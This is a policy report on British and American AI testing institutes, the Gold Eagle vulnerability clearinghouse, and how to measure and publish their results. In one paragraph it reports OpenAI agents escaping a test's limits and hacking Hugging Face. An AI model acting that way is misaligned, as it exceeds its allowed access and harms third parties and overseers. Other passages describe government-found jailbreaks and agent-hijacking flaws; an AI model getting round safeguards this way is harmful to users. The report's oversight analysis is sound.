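Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Data protection is especially important because attackers would want a list of unfixed flaws. In November, hackers got into some systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, as Greig (2026) reported in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*. FinCEN's account does not connect the breach to Gold Eagle, but companies may now be more cautious about sending sensitive information to the Treasury.

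A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that reports a flaw in its own systems could be giving evidence to its regulator or to someone who wants to sue it (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection, but Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026. Banks and utilities want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A White House official told The Record that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

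### Getting defensive tools to small organisations

CISA was poorly placed to help small hospitals and utilities when a White House order gave it that job. The week before, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA's resources were shrinking and that former officials doubted it could still prepare utilities and banks for AI-assisted attacks.

OpenAI has since offered some of this help itself. In September it announced Daybreak for America, which will give local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks access to its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). It is also training state and local defenders through an existing information-sharing centre. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports that the wider Daybreak programme already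 had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, but the users it names are cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement, which are not the organisations with the fewest staff.

Errol Weiss, security chief at the health sector's information-sharing centre, told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidised access could bring essential protection to hospitals at the "last mile". But access will help only if someone at the hospital has time to act on what the model finds. A rural hospital with one IT technician can't do much with a list of 300 flaws, most of them in software that only the supplier can change. It probably needs a short list of urgent fixes and someone to help install them, so Gold Eagle's ranking may help it more than a powerful model would.

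The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Executive Order Tracker* points out that the order names rural hospitals and community banks among those to be helped, but not minority-owned banks or the city hospitals that treat poorer patients. The order lists these only as examples, so CISA could include the others. A company that pays for the access itself can choose who receives it.

### A hospital buys a product

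A British hospital wants software that reads referral letters from family doctors and marks the urgent ones. A small company sells such a product, built on a frontier model that it accesses over the internet. Several bodies each check part of the product.

| Who | What they check | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Whether the model could help attackers, and how well its safeguards hold | How well it reads a referral letter |
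| The product's maker | Whether the product works as designed, and what could harm patients | Changes to the model that the developer does not announce |
| Assurance firm, if someone hires one | Accuracy on a sample of letters, for one version | Later versions |
| Medical devices regulator | Whether the product meets the rules for devices, if it counts as one | Products that fall outside the definition |
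| Data protection regulator | Whether the hospital and the maker handle patient data lawfully | Clinical mistakes |
| Care inspectorate | Whether the hospital gives safe care overall | Faults inside the software |
| The hospital | Results on its own letters, and how staff use them | The same fault in other hospitals |

Now the developer updates its model. The new version is better at almost everything, but it is slightly more likely to miss details at the ends of long letters, where a doctor may have mentioned unexplained weight loss, a possible sign of cancer. The institute has no reason to test for this, and the assurance firm's certificate covers only the old version. The maker is responsible for its product, but it may not know that the product needs retesting unless its contract requires the developer to report changes.

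Perhaps 60 hospitals use products built on this model, and each misses one extra urgent referral a month. That looks like bad luck to any one hospital, but together they miss an extra 720 a year. The devices regulator collects reports of faults in particular products, so if the hospitals bought from five different makers, it may see five small problems instead of one large one. The institute knows the model well but doesn't routinely receive hospitals' incident reports.

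None of these bodies has the job of adding up the harm from one model across all the products that use it. DSIT's planned central function for monitoring AI risks might have done so, but DSIT no longer exists. The devices regulator could start by requiring makers to record which model and version each product runs on, and by asking for the same information on its incident form.

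## Judging whether the taskforce works

Nobody can count the attacks that a testing institute has prevented. If its testers find a way past a model's safeguards and the developer blocks it, a criminal who would have used it fails or never tries, and leaves no record either way. A year without attacks could mean that the institute did its job well, or that nobody was planning one.

Much of the evidence about whether a taskforce works is confidential. Testers report to developers and ministers in private, and a developer has little reason to announce that a government found a flaw its own staff had missed. Even when outsiders learn that a flaw was found and fixed, they can't tell whether the developer would soon have found it anyway.

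That last doubt is the easiest to reduce, because developers can keep lists of the faults they already know about. In an invented example, a company's own testers have found 30 faults in a new model. Government testers, working separately, find 12. Nine of those are already on the company's list, so the government testers have added three.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. The company had found nine of the government's 12, or three quarters. If it finds about three quarters of all faults, the 30 it found suggest a total of about 40. Together the teams found 33, which leaves about seven undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults first.

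Neither the British nor the American testing centre appears to publish figures like these. Most of what they publish describes their own activities, such as running tests or briefing ministers. Results are what other people then do differently, as when a developer fixes a fault or a minister changes a decision. Effects are the harm those changes prevent.

### What the published figures prove

By 5 May 2026 CAISI, the American centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first company agreements in August 2024, a respectable rate for a centre with $10 million a year. The figure shows that the centre was busy. Some of the models were still unreleased when NIST published it, so at least some of the centre's access came before release. But NIST seems to have counted tests before and after release together, and it did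 not report what the testers found or whether anyone changed anything as a result, so it is possible that none of the evaluations led to changes.

Britain had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but that figure measures activity. Its count of vulnerabilities comes closer to measuring results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, citing the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the institute's ministry at the time. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) also counts dozens, found in tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. These may well be the same vulnerabilities, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

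Finding a vulnerability counts as a result only once somebody fixes it. Beaumont, then the institute's director, wrote that it had "helped fix" critical vulnerabilities, and ministers made a similar claim in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). Neither said how many were fixed or how long the fixes took.

Totals can also mislead because they count different things. Beaumont mentions 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to trick AI agents. These are successful attacks, many of which could exploit the same weakness, whereas one of the "dozens" might be a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. A minister who saw only the totals might think the Gray Swan exercise had been a thousand times more productive.

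The best public evidence of results comes from the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In the same month Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a universal jailbreak in one of its safeguard systems, and that it had restructured the system instead of fixing only that flaw.

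In both cases a named developer made a change because of a government test. But CAISI found OpenAI's flaws in a product already on sale, so that case provides evidence of quick repair but little about testing before release. Both companies changed the protections around a model, not the model itself. They also chose which cases to publicise, and a company is unlikely to publicise a warning it ignored.

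Evidence about the institute's effects is much weaker. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. That should stop some attackers. But developers also had commercial reasons to improve their safeguards, and nobody knows how much of the improvement is due to the institute.

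Figures on real attacks can mislead in the other direction. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The rise does not show that the testers failed, because criminals can use downloadable models that no tester could have held back, and victims may have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks.

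The same hearing provided the clearest example of the institute influencing a decision. Burnham read out the institute's warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He said his intervention had come from the institute and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. That day he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

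It is hard to say how much the letter changed. Burnham had promised in September, two months before it arrived, to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, and he asked the institute to publish the letter. Politicians often use expert advice to explain decisions they have largely made. Even so, a prime minister naming his source in front of a committee is better evidence of the institute's influence than a count of its briefings.

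### The dispute over publication

A detailed report on a dangerous model can help people misuse it. If testers publish the prompts that got past a safeguard, anyone can use them until the developer fixes the safeguard. Developers also give testers versions of their models without safeguards on the understanding that the testers will be discreet, and they might share less if they expected bad publicity.

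Without published reports, outsiders cannot tell whether a taskforce is careful or timid in its testing. Other researchers cannot check its methods for mistakes, and legislators have to take the taskforce's word that it is worth the money.

The United States has tried both approaches. In late 2024 its institute published results from tests it ran jointly with Britain on two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). De Mooy places the instruction within days of 2 June, when the president signed his order on AI security.

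The centre kept publishing some assessments after the reported instruction. NIST lists one of GLM-5.2, which must date from after the instruction because the model was only released on 16 June. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July, and one of GLM-5.3 came after that model's release in August. All three models are Chinese. The centre may well have stopped publishing research on American models, but ABC News was too sweeping when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

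A respectable reason for the difference is that anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a report on it reveals nothing a company shared in confidence. But the 2024 reports show that protecting American developers' secrets need not prevent publication. If a centre publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones, its work will look to foreign buyers like part of a sales campaign, however good its tests are.

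Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By November, according to ABC News, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more prominence and money. Neither group can check its view without published results. The administration has also refused to release key documents on its secret testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

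ABC News contrasts this with American car safety, where officials crash cars into walls and publish the data. The comparison is fair for overall results but not for every detail, because the transcript of a successful jailbreak, unlike a crash rating, can be followed as instructions.

Britain's AI Security Institute has become more open over time. For two years it shared its results primarily within government and with companies, as its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges. The trends report of December 2025 gave aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Aggregates can show the public how fast models are improving, but they don't help a hospital choose between two suppliers. In 2026 the institute published detailed results for several named models, including some it had tested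 before release.

Developers can also limit what outside evaluators publish. At the November hearing, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of those cuts may have protected real secrets, but readers can't check whether they did.

De Mooy wants yearly figures on American reviews, which would be a workable compromise because the technical findings would stay classified. Officials would have to end each review with one of five outcomes: let the release proceed, attach conditions, limit who gets the model, delay it for a fixed period, or restrict it under a named law. If they failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, who investigates a department from inside.

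Congress would learn a good deal if officials reported that they had reviewed 14 models in a year and delayed two, but it still wouldn't know whether the tests were any good. A testing body should therefore also let security-cleared outsiders, perhaps from an allied institute, repeat a sample of its tests.

### What auditors and committees have found

Auditors have paid more attention to adoption than to testing. In March 2024 Britain's National Audit Office reported that 32 of the 87 public bodies it had surveyed were using AI, typically for one or two tasks. A year later the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who follow up the auditors' work, found that government had no systematic way to collect and share lessons from its pilots. The committee also worried that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were old. It was concerned about secrecy too, because public bodies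 had published only 33 records by January 2025 under the official standard for disclosing how they use algorithms.

In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The increase measures how quickly agencies adopted the tools, but not how many of the uses improved a service.

No audit office appears to have published a value-for-money study of UK AISI or its American counterpart. Britain now has a good reason to commission one, because ministers used the Budget to add £500 million to be split among tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for councils, hospitals and schools. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how it would be split. If ministers count all of it as spending on AI security, auditors will find it hard to judge the institute's share.

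Parliamentary committees have looked more closely at testing. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but listed gaps including independent verification of developers' safety claims and compulsory reporting of incidents. It had opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, who also explained how they work with the institute, and the institute appeared last.

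Questioning the companies and the testers on the same day is a good way for MPs to find contradictions between their accounts. But MPs cannot inspect confidential test results as an auditor could, so their praise is based largely on what witnesses chose to tell them.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights also examined how AI can harm people's rights, including when public bodies use it. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covers discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting a remedy. It lists a lack of transparency and the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. Those limits are a problem for departments whose main safeguard is an official who checks the model's work.

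### The argument over UK AISI's future

Hardly anyone in the debate of late 2026 criticises the institute's staff or tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it highly effective and count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Critics question how much even a very good laboratory can achieve without legal powers. In October, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

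In July, several of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, then wrote to the AI minister in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules required companies to report such incidents. An institute that tests models when developers invite it may learn about an accident inside a company only if the company chooses to tell it.

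The AI bill that ministers planned in 2024 would have moved the institute to arm's length and made the companies' voluntary promises binding, according to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The human rights committee has since called for a new oversight body with enforcement powers and for regulation of the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). A separate regulator would also make the institute easier to judge, because Parliament could hold the regulator responsible for what companies do and the institute responsible for the quality of its evidence.

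Other proposals would give the institute more work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to lead research on verification technologies and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions, in addition to helping British assurance firms. They suggest a partnership with ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Burnham has asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and has offered its expertise to other countries.

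The ARIA partnership would need careful handling because ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, formerly vice-chair of the 2023 taskforce's advisory board, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain at ARIA. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter. If ARIA helped to choose the institute's research, other developers could reasonably ask what Anthropic might learn from it.

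Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also narrow the institute's work. They say it should rely less on early access to models and should not become a research funder. The institute already awards grants, so following the advice on funding would mean giving them up.

The events of 2026 are a stronger argument for giving the institute new powers than for giving it new tasks. It lost access to American models in September because it had no leverage, and a larger research programme would not have changed that. Work on international standards is a reasonable exception, because the institute's experts already know which safeguards fail. But each new task also needs its own measure of success, or activity in one field will hide poor results in another.

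### A one-page scorecard

A taskforce could publish five measures each year without revealing any technical findings.

1. Major releases tested in time: the share of important new models for which the developer had the test results at least five working days before launch. Someone outside the taskforce should decide which releases count.
2. Days from finding to fix: the median for serious faults, including those that are still open.
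3. Staff turnover: the share of technical staff who left during the year.
4. Pilots stopped on evidence: of the pilots that missed targets set in advance, the share that the government ended.
5. Decisions influenced: the number of decisions for which the person responsible confirms in writing what they would have done without the taskforce's evidence.

**All the numbers in this table are invented.** They describe a taskforce that does both testing and adoption.

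| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *Activity* | | |
| Evaluations completed | 40 | 60 |
| Briefings for ministers | 20 | 40 |
| *Scorecard* | | |
| Major releases tested in time | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Median days from finding to fix | 12 | 60 |
| Technical staff who left | 5 of 50 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Failing pilots stopped | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Decisions influenced | 5 | 2 |

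The taskforce became less useful in its second year, even though evaluations rose by half and briefings to ministers doubled. It mostly tested downloadable models, which it could test without anyone's permission, while several developers sent their new models too late. The staff who left included the people who used to chase developers for fixes, and ministers acted on fewer briefings than before.

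A taskforce could easily overstate how quickly faults are fixed by leaving out those still open. In its second year, the taskforce reported 20 serious faults. Developers fixed 11 of them, after 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 20, 30, 50 and 70 days, and the other nine have been open for more than 70 days. The median for the 11 fixed faults is 10 days, which looks like an improvement on the year before. The median for all 20 is 60 days, halfway between the tenth and eleventh fix times.

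The other measures also need care. With only ten major releases a year, one late model changes the first result by ten percentage points. Turnover will jump whenever a group of two-year contracts ends, and very low turnover could mean the staff have lost touch with the companies. A department could improve its record on pilots by starting a few it already planned to stop. "Decisions influenced" should include decisions to do nothing, because a test showing that a feared danger is small can keep a government from making a serious mistake.

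Outsiders could fill in very little of this scorecard for UK AISI. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release in November 2026 but did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5 before they launched in September, and ministers won't publish a full list. The public learns how long a fix took only when a developer volunteers it. The institute's leadership changes are public, but the overall turnover of its technical staff is not. The separate adoption taskforce is now responsible for pilots and should publish that row itself. The best entry for decisions influenced is Burnham's statement to MPs. The institute must already know most of the missing figures, and it could publish the first three rows without describing any vulnerabilities.
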